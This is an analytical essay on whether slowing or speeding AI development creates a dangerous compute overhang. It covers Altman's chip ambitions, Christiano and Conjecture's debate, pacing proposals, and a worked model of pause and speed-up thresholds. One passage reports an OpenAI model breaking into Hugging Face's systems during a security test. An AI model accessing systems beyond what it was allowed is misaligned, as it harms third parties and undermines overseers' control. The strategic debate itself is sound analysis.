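In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise as much as $7 trillion for making AI chips. The next day, journalist Garrison Lovely's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, published in Obsolete, compared this plan with a post Altman had written a year earlier. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise the full amount, but calculated that even one per cent would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. If compute limits how fast takeoff can go, making much more of it would speed takeoff up. Lovely wrote that the plan would enlarge the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about, and invited him to say so if he had changed his mind. A critic quoted in a forum discussion of the article shared Dickens's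 suspicion, and thought nobody who wanted so much more hardware could credibly cite the danger of an overhang.

Altman's chip plan exposes a gap in the case for moving fast. A successful model makes investors want to pay for more chips, but the case treats chip supply as growing at its own pace, regardless of how much of it developers use. New factories take years to build, so many of the extra chips would arrive late, when more compute does most to shorten the last stage of AI development.

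As a simplified example, suppose developers could promptly train with ten times the compute of the largest run so far, and the compute available to them grows tenfold every three years. Models much stronger than today's need a hundred times that run's compute, and models that could cause a catastrophe need ten thousand times. Methods stay the same. If developers hold back, they keep their tenfold reserve until the much stronger models appear, and then competition drives them to use all of it at once. If they race, they use the reserve now and new chips as they arrive.

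| | Late time begins | AI able to cause a catastrophe arrives | Length of late time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers hold back | Year 6 | Year 9 | 3 years |
| They race; supply still grows tenfold every 3 years | Year 3 | Year 9 | 6 years |
| They race; supply grows tenfold every 2 years | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| They race; supply grows tenfold every 18 months | Year 1.5 | Year 4.5 | 3 years |

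Racing can use up today's overhang completely and still leave less time overall, depending on how much it speeds up the supply of chips. If it has no effect on supply, racing is clearly beneficial, because three years of early time become three years of late time and the catastrophic models come no sooner. If racing makes supply grow tenfold every two years, developers lose four years of early time and gain only one year of late time. If it doubles the rate at which supply grows, racing adds no late time, and the catastrophic models arrive four and a half years earlier.

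OpenAI's history contains some direct evidence on how much of the growth in chips impressive models cause. Around 2017, Pachocki recalls, several of the company's research projects kept getting better results as they used more compute, so it sought "much more compute than we had originally planned". In the wider market, Lovely reports that demand for AI chips outran supply after ChatGPT and drove up prices. Elon Musk complained in May 2023 that the chips were considerably harder to get than drugs, and that summer the market value of Nvidia, which designs most of them, passed $1 trillion. High prices and profits normally lead companies to build more factories.

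The sums later grew much larger. In 2025 OpenAI reached deals for computing worth up to $1.5 trillion. A company whose models had impressed nobody would have been very unlikely to get commitments on that scale.

Still, the compute used to train AI models was growing before ChatGPT. It increased roughly a hundred-million-fold between 2010 and early 2024, according to Lovely, and much of that increase came before most people had heard of OpenAI. Some of it would have happened anyway as chips improved, and some was a response to earlier successes in AI. The share caused by those successes is uncertain but probably substantial. The case for racing depends on that share being small, because in the example even a modest change in the growth rate cancels most of the benefit.

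If a single company's model has a negligible effect on the supply of chips, it can't have a large effect on the overhang. Supporters might argue that the model adds little to investment in chips, since a rival would have produced something similar a few months later and excited investors just as much. That may be true, but the rival would also have used the spare compute by then.

A better defence of the chip plans is that chips in constant use are not an overhang. On this view, the danger comes from computers that sit idle or do other work until someone discovers how to run a superintelligence on them. If every new chip goes straight into an AI data centre, AI capabilities rise as the chips arrive, and developers see problems while the models are still fairly weak. AI chips are also designed for the kinds of model that companies train today, so a radically new kind of AI might run badly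 on them.

Steady use does prevent the sort of jump that a five-year ban on training might produce. But most chips in use at a given moment need not be training the strongest model. Many are used to answer customers' questions, and their owner could move them to a larger training run or to running thousands of copies of an AI researcher. A laboratory whose models had begun to improve themselves would have a strong motive to do that. The definition of overhang that matters for a pause concerns what developers could quickly do with their compute, so chips already in use count to the extent that their owners can redirect them. Contracts with customers and the difficulty of making distant data centres work together limit how fast that could happen, but don't rule it out.

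The defence also concerns smoothness more than speed. Progress without jumps can still be too fast for anyone to keep up with, but Altman called a slow takeoff the safest. Producing more chips and using all of them promptly would make takeoff both smoother and faster.

### What OpenAI's leaders say about takeoff now

Altman has since come to think that takeoff is under way. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a mostly cheerful post from June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He was less relaxed in February 2026, when he told an interviewer that the world was not prepared and, as Vibe Code HQ's *Sam Altman* reports, spoke of a "faster takeoff than I originally thought".

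By September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing its development, possibly alongside other laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). In *An Alien Mind*, published the same week, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers shared safety standards, and he called racing at all costs absurd. He did not think that greatly accelerating research was the right collective choice. OpenAI was nonetheless directing its own research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

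On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but they still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" in a podcast released on 6 December, but said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if developers let AI improve itself without restriction. He wanted "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go".

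These statements do not contradict the 2023 post, which combined an early arrival with slowing down at critical junctures. A supporter can say that the first part of the plan is over and the second has begun. But an early arrival was supposed to make takeoff slower, and by 2026 Altman thought takeoff was faster than he had expected. This is evidence against the prediction, though it doesn't refute it, since takeoff might have been faster still if developers had waited. The enormous growth in chips is one plausible explanation for the faster takeoff.

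Pachocki now gives a different reason for speed. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to secure computer systems against other AI and to protect against rogue agents. Others favour acceleration so that people alive today would live to enjoy the cures and wealth that AI might bring. Both arguments would hold even without a compute overhang.

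The early years have already passed, and it is not yet clear whether companies will carry out the slow half of the plan. There are small signs that they might. On the day that OpenAI proposed its limits, its rival Anthropic announced that it would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Delays of a few weeks are little to gain for the years given up early, and the plan will have worked only if much longer delays follow.

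## Those who keep the overhang argument and reject acceleration

Someone can believe that slowing AI builds up a dangerous overhang and still oppose speeding it up. To hold both views, they need a further premise that stops the first from justifying acceleration. Such premises are easy to invent, so it matters whether there is any reason to believe one besides wanting to avoid that conclusion.

### An offset that covers only part of the cost

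Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has given numerical estimates for one such position. Between 2017 and 2020 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is then trained to produce outputs they would rate highly. Some people who worried about AI thought this research did harm because it made models more useful and profitable, and so made dangerous models arrive sooner. Christiano replied that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. He argued that people would have taken longer to realise what models could do, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they found out.

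That is an overhang of untapped ability, but Christiano reasons about compute in much the same way. If laboratories bought every available AI chip today, they could train bigger models next year. The next increase would have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. If campaigners hold spending down, it has further to rise later and will rise faster. Christiano would much rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.

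Christiano thought that these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF, and his position depends on their not clawing back all of them. Suppose AI looks a year more advanced than it otherwise would. Christiano finds it very plausible that powerful AI then arrives half a year sooner. On that estimate, the speed-up share, the fraction of a present speed-up that survives as an earlier arrival date, is one half. Impressive models attract money and people, but making chips, training newcomers and building products still take time, and those processes move forward by less than a year. The speed-up therefore removes a year of early time and adds half a year of late time. If a late year does twice as much for safety as an early one, the loss and the gain cancel.

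Christiano made a similar estimate for language model agents, programs that repeatedly call on a language model to plan and carry out a task. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot, a little extra money could later produce a big improvement. Christiano guessed that each day of acceleration from better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days. He concluded that researchers should worry less about publishing what agents can do. But he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents for the sake of safety and "would strongly discourage anyone from pursuing it", partly because commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements.

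Only some kinds of progress can give time back. If chips, money, staff and ideas all moved forward by a day, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner, so the average give-back is zero. Christiano thinks the give-back is positive for software and for investment in machine learning, and well below zero for more or better chips. If he is right, speeding up chip-making by a day would bring powerful AI forward by more than a day. His reasoning therefore doesn't support a laboratory building more chip factories to avoid an overhang.

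Christiano also accepts that acceleration was once a good idea. He thinks its expected effect probably "switched from being net positive to net negative" around the time of GPT-3 (2020). If people had built GPT-3 in 2010, he thinks, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but further growth would have been slower and the world would have had longer to respond. He also thinks that training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers, would have reduced the risk. By 2023 he thought acceleration did harm on balance, because society was putting much more effort into understanding the AI it already had, and training was set to grow by another five orders of magnitude "distressingly quickly". He added that he would fairly likely decide in retrospect that he had dated the switch too early.

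### Conjecture's criticism and the replies

The AI safety company Conjecture criticized this reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It mainly objected that nobody can clearly separate closing an overhang from discovering new abilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. According to Conjecture, a few people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Once it was public, laboratories trained models to use it, and the models improved significantly. On this account, the slow spread delayed those improvements, and hurrying to close the gap would have brought them sooner.

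Conjecture also pointed out that developers have no theory for determining which abilities are safe in which model. It compared each advance to rolling a die that becomes more heavily loaded against humanity as models improve. It wanted the case for acceleration to be overwhelming, a much higher standard than ordinary arguments have to meet. Its reasons were that money and prestige reward people for finding arguments to accelerate, and that a single group can act on one without asking anybody else.

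Christiano disputed the history. He thought chain-of-thought prompting became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, that people inside laboratories had already discussed it many times, and that the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive. If he is right, closing the gap early in this case would have done little good or harm.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher whose doubts about slowing AI Conjecture had also quoted, objected to a graph in which Conjecture drew AI capability as an exponential curve to argue that even a small early push would bring catastrophe significantly closer. Shah said the "small" push in the graph equalled a third to a half of all the time left. On a curve that doubles at a fixed interval, a sudden doubling brings every later milestone forward by only one interval, however early it comes. Conjecture replied that it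 had meant the graph only to illustrate compounding. Shah's point is correct for that curve, though another commenter noted that early pushes might matter more if progress feeds on itself and grows faster than exponentially.

The same commenter set out when closing an overhang would be obviously good:

- somebody is almost certain to close it sooner or later;
- nobody spends more on AI because the results are impressive;
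- researchers do not use their extra time with the better models to find further improvements;
- the overhang is not the only thing standing between the world and AGI.

The commenter's ideal case was a button that instantly completed half of all the remaining research, followed by a pause exactly as long as that research would have taken. AGI would still arrive on the same date, but people would have had far longer with fairly advanced models. Real speed-ups fall well short of this. In a separate discussion of RLHF, one critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had been worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that was far too high, because people would soon have noticed how good the models were anyway, by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. His own wild guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

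Shah objected that the commenter seemed to reject any action with a bad effect, however large its good effects. The commenter then fell back on the claim that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm from the lost time. This is a better claim, but it needs estimates to support it. Shah complained that people kept asserting it and then talking about burdens of proof. Conjecture declined to build a quantitative model, since nobody understood progress in enough detail.

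One piece of evidence in the exchange counts against Christiano. If fast progress now meant slower progress later, a lull should have followed an unusually large advance. A researcher at AI Impacts, describing unpublished work on past progress in AI and other technologies, reported no such effect, with later progress continuing at the same proportional rate. The data were few and the analysis was not rigorous. Most of the technologies were also still growing exponentially, so a slowdown might have shown up only later. Still, this is the only systematic check anyone offered, and it suggests that the give-back may be less than half.

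The two sides disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both thought acceleration had once been good and later became bad, but Conjecture put the change at GPT-2, about a year earlier than Christiano did.

Christiano's extra premise is that later progress recovers only part of the time lost, and that late time is not valuable enough to make up for the rest. His reasons do not depend on disliking acceleration, since factories and training courses do take time. He also applies the premise where it favours acceleration, as with GPT-4 in 2012, which he would be unlikely to do if he only wanted to avoid endorsing acceleration.

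But the premise doesn't imply that slowing down and speeding up are both harmful. Suppose developers made up half of a one-year pause afterwards, just as they lose half of the gain from a one-year burst. The pause would add a year of early time and remove half a year of late time, the reverse of the burst. If a late year were worth less than two early ones, the pause would help and the burst would harm. If it were worth more, the pause would harm and the burst would help. An argument that both are harmful therefore requires the two fractions to differ. Christiano reports feeling ambivalent about many forms of pause, so he doesn't make the strong claim that the objection attacks, that both are harmful.

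### Steady progress without stops and restarts

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued against interrupting AI development, because stopping for a while and then removing all the limits would make a fast takeoff more likely. One of her critics, who wanted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous models, objected that nobody was proposing to remove all the limits afterwards, since the stop was meant to last until stronger international rules could replace it. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not guarantee permanent rules, and that the pause would end if governments never agreed on them.

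Belrose's claim holds only under Stein-Perlman's two conditions, that the pause ends suddenly and that progress then largely catches up. Otherwise progress may recover gradually and only in part, and powerful AI would arrive later but after a somewhat shorter final stage. Belrose ranked the abrupt restart as only the second-largest harm, and she would oppose a worldwide halt even without a restart. If governments managed to enforce a halt, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40%, compared with 1–2% for a catastrophe caused by a technical failure of alignment.

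By 2026, much of the discussion had moved from stopping AI to controlling its speed. On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the resulting systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing progress, but did not yet ask for any change of speed.

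Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the statement, wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), a later post by Mowshowitz, quotes both Ball and Daniel Eth, who wrote that pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not fitting a car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

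The policy analyst Samuel Hammond gives the most concrete reason for wanting a steady rate of progress. Until recently, he argues, human delays left months between new models, which people used to test each model and adapt to it. He expects that once AI automates AI research, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 could come at least every 24 hours. He proposes that companies agree on artificial buffers between large steps. Like the overhang argument, this is a worry about abrupt progress, but the cause would be AI improving itself, with or without spare chips.

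Other proposals treat the current pace as already too fast. In September 2026, state legislators behind three laws on frontier AI published a letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that called the pace "breakneck" and urged laboratories to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately. Under a plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. One writer on LessWrong wanted a year of progress at the 2025 rate to take five to ten years. Governments would impose this limit as soon as they could and keep it until superintelligence arrived, so they would not have to choose the right moment to stop or restart.

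Commenters on the LessWrong proposal were unconvinced that a slowdown was better than a pause. They replied that the right rate is as hard to choose as the right moment, that a simple ban is easier to enforce, and that governments could pause first and then let progress resume slowly. One commenter answered the worry that nobody would know when to end a pause by saying that nobody knows when it is safe to keep going either. Another wanted progress in steps instead of at a steady rate, with a stop after each step until scientists understood the strongest existing systems.

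Letting AI advance at a slow, steady rate does not by itself prevent an overhang. Suppose the compute available to developers quadruples every year and a rule lets their largest training run quadruple only every five years. If they begin with no compute to spare, after five years they could do a run 256 times larger than the rule allows. Under a complete pause, the ratio would be 1,024. On a logarithmic scale, the slowdown builds up four-fifths as much overhang as the pause, so if the rule then collapsed, the jump would be nearly as bad. Anyone who prefers a slowdown to a pause because of the overhang is therefore relying on the rule to last, or on chip-making to slow down as well.

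How AI is slowed also matters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* criticises six-month pauses in training and bans on new data centres. It favours limiting the compute that companies use for internal research, to slow the discovery of better methods. Companies could still use the restricted chips to serve customers, but they could also return them to research as soon as the limit lapsed.

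The legislators and the LessWrong writer clearly accept that a slower pace than today's would be better, so the objection doesn't work against them. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement leaves open whether a slower pace than today's would be better. Ball is content to go faster than now, but he thinks a slower pace than the one about to come would be better. The objection relies on acceleration being unacceptable, but he accepts some of it, and only a much larger acceleration would trouble him. People who argue about whether AI should go "faster" often disagree, without noticing, about whether to compare with this year's speed or with the speed they expect next year.

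All these people need the premise that sudden changes of speed do the harm. It has independent support, because the overhang argument already assumes that abrupt progress is more dangerous than gradual progress. But it doesn't rule out a smooth acceleration over several years or a smooth slowdown, since neither involves a stop or a restart. To object to the smooth acceleration, a person has to say that it leaves less time for safety work. That is a good reason, but it also favours the smooth slowdown. This premise alone therefore can't justify keeping the present speed over both alternatives.

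### Saving restraint for when it is worth most

A person may oppose a pause today because they want one later. If governments and companies will tolerate only so much slowing, it should happen when it does the most good. *Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* (2025) takes this view and recommends waiting until at least one major laboratory has AI that makes its research about ten times as productive, then making that period last as long as possible. It favors waiting because human researchers working alone get diminishing returns from extra time. The recommendation is a second-best, since stopping earlier and working on mind uploading would be preferable if it were feasible.

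Many people in the industry now speak in similar terms. Altman told reporters in July 2026 that he had discussed with the White House "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Until that month, Mowshowitz thought it was too early to force laboratories to slow down and that the tools for doing so were poor. He wanted companies to move resources into safety and governments to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, because there would be no time to prepare once a slowdown became urgent. Then, during a security test, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August he still thought a full pause was unwarranted, but said this could change quickly.

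The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Carlsmith summarises, reaches a related conclusion by considering only people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives, some of them lose that chance with every year of delay, so a delay is worthwhile only while it reduces the danger fast enough. In his model, the best delay is generally a few years at most, even when the danger starts very high, and the best time for it is once developers have the most advanced systems that they can make safe.

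Suppose governments can sustain two years of slowing in total, and a late year is worth two early ones. Saving both years for later then gives them the equivalent of four early years instead of two. That is a reason not to pause now, regardless of how much compute would pile up, but it doesn't justify speeding up, because racing doesn't give governments a third year of slowing. A later slowdown would also need inspectors, treaties and ways to check what other countries' chips are doing. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement says that the world lacks these tools today, and racing would leave less time to develop them.

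There is good independent evidence that restraints on AI development weaken over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. If the leading developers paused and that trend continued, a rogue developer with a tenth of their compute would match them in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research might well slow down during a pause, but AI that does research could also speed it up. A compute limit therefore starts to weaken as soon as it is imposed, and one imposed early may no longer be effective by the time the most dangerous models are near.

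It is less clear that slowing now uses up the willingness to slow later, since practice might increase that willingness. Inspectors who have enforced a mild limit know how to enforce a strict one, and companies that have seen rivals keep a small promise have more reason to trust a large one. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in 2026 that no one should do capabilities research at a leading laboratory, and that if one person or laboratory stopped, others would find it easier to stop.

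Carlsmith gives an example that supports Irving. In it, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if both hold back. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. But a country that expects its rival to hold back would add 40 percentage points to the risk by rushing, and may well prefer to hold back too. Because each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other, early signs of restraint could make later restraint more likely, while waiting for the ideal moment could lead everyone to expect a race.

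Grace has a further reason to doubt the advice to wait. She argues for considering restraint "at least while the degree of their apocalyptic tendencies is ambiguous", meaning while people do not yet know how dangerous the machines are. The advice to save restraint for later assumes that people will recognise the right moment and act on it. People can always say that next year's models will be more informative than this year's, so someone who keeps accepting that argument could put off slowing down until no time was left to do it.

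In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to ask for an immediate pause, and quoted what each company had promised to do if its models became too dangerous. OpenAI had said in 2025 that if its models reached a "critical" level of ability, it would halt further development until strong safeguards were in place. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had invoked that level only days before the letter, for a model called Astra. It had locked the model down, added precautions and slowed some development. But it showed no interest in an extended pause, and Altman still intended to push for Astra's release soon. A defender could say that the promise was meant to ensure safeguards, and that OpenAI was putting them in place. Even so, companies that save their restraint for later seem likely to show only a little of it when the time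 comes.

The premise here is that restraint is in limited supply and that using it now leaves less for later. The first claim is well supported and has nothing to do with acceleration. The second is a guess about politics, and the case against a mild slowdown today depends on it. Without it, someone who thinks late restraint is valuable could ask for some now and more later.

### Counting the overhang as one cost among several

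Carlsmith avoids most of these difficulties because he counts the overhang as only one possible harm of restraint and does not let it decide the matter. He supports serious work on "building the brakes", so that governments and companies could slow AI down if the evidence called for it. (He works for Anthropic but writes for himself.)

About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. He estimates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a further year's delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks delay could quite easily achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. An overhang is easy to include in this calculation by subtracting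 the harm it causes from the benefit of the delay.

The form of restraint he prefers would also leave less room for a sudden rush. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, with a real prospect of meeting it, and regulators could adjust the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. He thinks people are wrong to picture a single pause followed by a race that resumes unchanged "if the 'dam breaks'". Compute could still accumulate while developers waited for approval, but they would have to pass further checks before using all of it.

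Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could probably keep anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, mostly by controlling compute. He is much less sure beyond that, mainly because better methods are hard to police. Countries would also struggle to approve new models jointly, since a regulator that examined a model's safety might learn secrets and pass them to a rival. He wants both work on restraint and technical safety research, and disagrees with campaigners who would give up the research and push only for a ban.

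His main premise is that extra time reduces the danger on balance, at least for the first few years. This is a reason both to favour restraint and to oppose acceleration, so he doesn't need a separate argument against acceleration. If the downsides of restraint turned out to be larger than he expects, he would accept that it could be the wrong choice even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remained.

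## When slowing down and speeding up can both do harm: a worked calculation

Anyone who opposes both a pause and a speed-up believes that each would do more harm than good. Whether both beliefs can be true depends partly on arithmetic. The simple model below generalises Paul Christiano's estimate that a year of acceleration might bring powerful AI half a year closer. It is meant to check the logic of the objection, and its figures are invented unless a source is named.

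### The thresholds for a pause and a speed-up

The model values only the time people have to make AI safe before the arrival date, when AI able to cause a catastrophe first exists. An early year, spent with models about as strong as today's, counts as 1. A late year, spent with much stronger models, counts as w. If E early years and L late years remain, together they are worth

E + wL.

Suppose developers stop improving AI for a year, starting now. People gain one early year. Afterwards developers partly catch up, so the arrival date moves back by only d years. This d is the delay share, the fraction of the pause that survives as a later arrival date. Total time has grown by d years and early time by a whole year, so late time must have shrunk by 1 − d years. The pause changes the value of the remaining time by

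1 − w(1 − d),

which is negative, meaning the pause does harm, when w is greater than 1/(1 − d).

Now suppose developers instead acquire overnight the models they would have had in a year. People lose one early year. The arrival date comes forward by s years, where s is the speed-up share. Total time has shrunk by s years and early time by a whole year, so late time must have grown by 1 − s years. The speed-up changes the value by

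−1 + w(1 − s),

which is positive, meaning the speed-up helps, when w is greater than 1/(1 − s).

If d and s lie between 0 and 1, both thresholds are at least 1. So someone who thinks a late year is worth no more than an early one has no reason to fear the pause or want the speed-up, even if developers catch up completely. But many people who want to slow AI down do value late years more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, observe that advancing when it is safe leaves more time with capable AIs, which can help with safety research.

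### Equal shares

If d equals s, the two expressions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a pause is harmful exactly when a speed-up is helpful. Step 2 of the reductio, that if going slower is worse then going faster is better, therefore follows from the model when the shares are equal.

With both shares at 0.5, the dividing line is w = 2, as in Christiano's estimate. At w = 3, a one-year pause loses half an early year's worth of value and a one-year speed-up gains the same amount. At w = 1.5, the pause gains a quarter of an early year's worth and the speed-up loses the same amount. With these shares, no value of w makes both changes harmful. At exactly w = 2, neither makes any difference, so there is little reason to oppose a pause.

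Because w compares strong models with current ones, it changes as current models improve. Amodei thinks that slowing AI in 2023 "made little sense", since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Taken literally, this means an early year was worth almost nothing in 2023, so w was enormous, and a speed-up then would have helped unless s was very close to 1. Amodei doesn't draw that conclusion. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and if he is right, an early year is worth far more today than it was in 2023. A pause that would have done harm then could therefore help now, even if developers would catch up just as quickly.

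### Unequal shares

Suppose developers recover most of the time lost in a pause but keep most of the time gained in a speed-up, with d at 0.4 and s at 0.7. A pause now does harm once w exceeds about 1.67, while a speed-up helps only once w exceeds about 3.33. If w is between those figures, both do harm. The last two columns below give the change in value, in early years, when w is 2.5.

| d | s | A pause harms if w is above | A speed-up helps if w is above | Pause at w = 2.5 | Speed-up at w = 2.5 |
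|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.67 | 3.33 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 1.67 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

The middle row shows that someone can consistently oppose both pausing and speeding up, so the objection fails to prove that the overhang argument is absurd. But opposing both makes sense only within a limited range of w. With the same shares, someone who sets w at 4 should still want to speed up, and someone who sets it at 1.5 should still want to pause.

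In the bottom row, d exceeds s, and there is a range in which slowing down and speeding up would both be better than keeping the present pace. Without evidence about the shares, an opponent of a pause has no more reason to assume the middle row than an advocate of change has to assume the bottom one.

### What could make the shares differ

An abrupt restart would lower d. Leicht worries about halting progress and then resuming it from a worse position, which could happen if everyone restarts at once with more chips and less trust. The jump in research compute could come from machines already in use for other work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose making companies move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. If such a rule lapsed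 overnight, the company could immediately more than triple its compute for that research, even without any chips bought in the meantime. Phasing the rule out would preserve more of the delay.

Lasting investment would raise s. In the earlier example of developers who race to use up spare compute, s is 0 if racing has no effect on the supply of chips. If racing makes supply grow tenfold every two years, four early years are lost and the arrival date comes three years sooner, so s is 0.75. If supply grows tenfold every 18 months, s is 1. If supply responded even more strongly, s would exceed 1, and the speed-up would reduce late time as well as early time.

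However, if good results attract money that stays, a year without results might drive money away for good, and d would rise along with s. There is a gap only if investment responds more strongly to success than to interruption. There is some reason to think it does, because a speed-up can lead companies to build new chip factories, while a year's pause in training would leave most existing factories standing and researchers would still know the methods they have published.

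That is the kind of reason the reply needs, because it describes something that happens when development stops or accelerates. Without such a cause, the gap amounts to an assumption that the effects of changing speed happen to shift at AI's current speed, which is the coincidence the reversal test is meant to expose.

Nor would an ordinary curve in the relationship be enough. Gan's scenario, in which growing compute by itself doubles research speed every twelve months and takeoff lasts 18, contains no panic at the restart and no extra investment. A twelve-month pause at the start delays the end by about five months, so d is about 0.44. The same equation can be adapted to a laboratory that receives its first year of research free. The laboratory finishes in month T, where

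2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1,

so T is about 10.4. It finishes some seven and a half months early, and s is about 0.63. The shares differ because research keeps getting faster. After a pause, the laboratory makes up the missing research at the end, when it works fastest. The free research spares it work that it would have done somewhat earlier and more slowly.

But if the pause and the speed-up last one month instead of twelve, the shares are 0.36 and 0.37. In any model where the arrival date responds smoothly, the two shares converge as the changes get smaller, and so do the two thresholds. Someone who relies on a smooth curve can therefore reject both a large pause and a large speed-up, but will almost always have to accept a small change in one direction. To reject every change in both directions, they need something that happens as soon as anyone departs from the present pace, such as the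 fixed effort of negotiating a treaty or a burst of competition when it lapses.

Gan's scenario also shows a weakness in the model, which assumes that all the catching up shortens late time. Suppose late time begins at the level of ability the laboratory would normally reach after twelve months. After a year's pause, the laboratory reaches that level in about seven months and finishes the rest in 4.2 months instead of six. The pause has added seven early months and removed fewer than two late ones, so it does harm only if w exceeds about 3.9. The formula 1/(1 − d) gives a threshold of 1.8. A rebound that ends before models become much stronger does far less damage than the same amount of catching up near the end.

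### When each late year is worth less than the one before

So far, the model has valued every late year equally. If each additional late year is worth less than the one before, a pause and a speed-up can both do harm even when d equals s, because the late time a pause removes is worth more than the late time a speed-up adds.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a reason to expect this. He assumes that safety researchers make only moderate progress before AGI exists, because they cannot yet examine the system that will matter most. Once they can, progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, then fast for about a year. The easier problems then run out, and progress returns to roughly its pre-AGI rate for several years before becoming very slow. These rates are assumptions, but researchers would plausibly try the most promising ideas first.

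In this example, both shares are 0.5, and successive late years are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 early years. The effect of a one-year change depends on how many late years the current pace will leave.

| Late time at the present pace | One-year pause | One-year speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 years | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 years | +0.5 | −0.75 |

Suppose the present pace leaves two late years. A pause adds an early year worth 1 but removes half of a late year worth 3, for a net loss of 0.5. A speed-up removes an early year worth 1 and adds half of a late year worth only 1, which is also a net loss of 0.5. Both do harm only if the present pace leaves between 1.75 and 2.25 late years. Developers should speed up if it leaves less than that and pause if it leaves more.

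So diminishing value implies that some pace is best, but it gives no reason to think that investment and chip production have led to that pace. Defending today's pace this way would require knowing how long the late period will last to within about three months either way, in a field where forecasters disagree by years.

The value of each additional late year might fall slowly or not at all. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Suppose a solution needs ten years of work on strong models and a partial solution is of little use. Then the third late year might be worth less than the tenth, and a pause and a speed-up could both be better than the present pace. Amodei is more hopeful, and believes an extra year or two before models reach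 critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. That fits a curve that is steep at first, though it doesn't show where the curve flattens.

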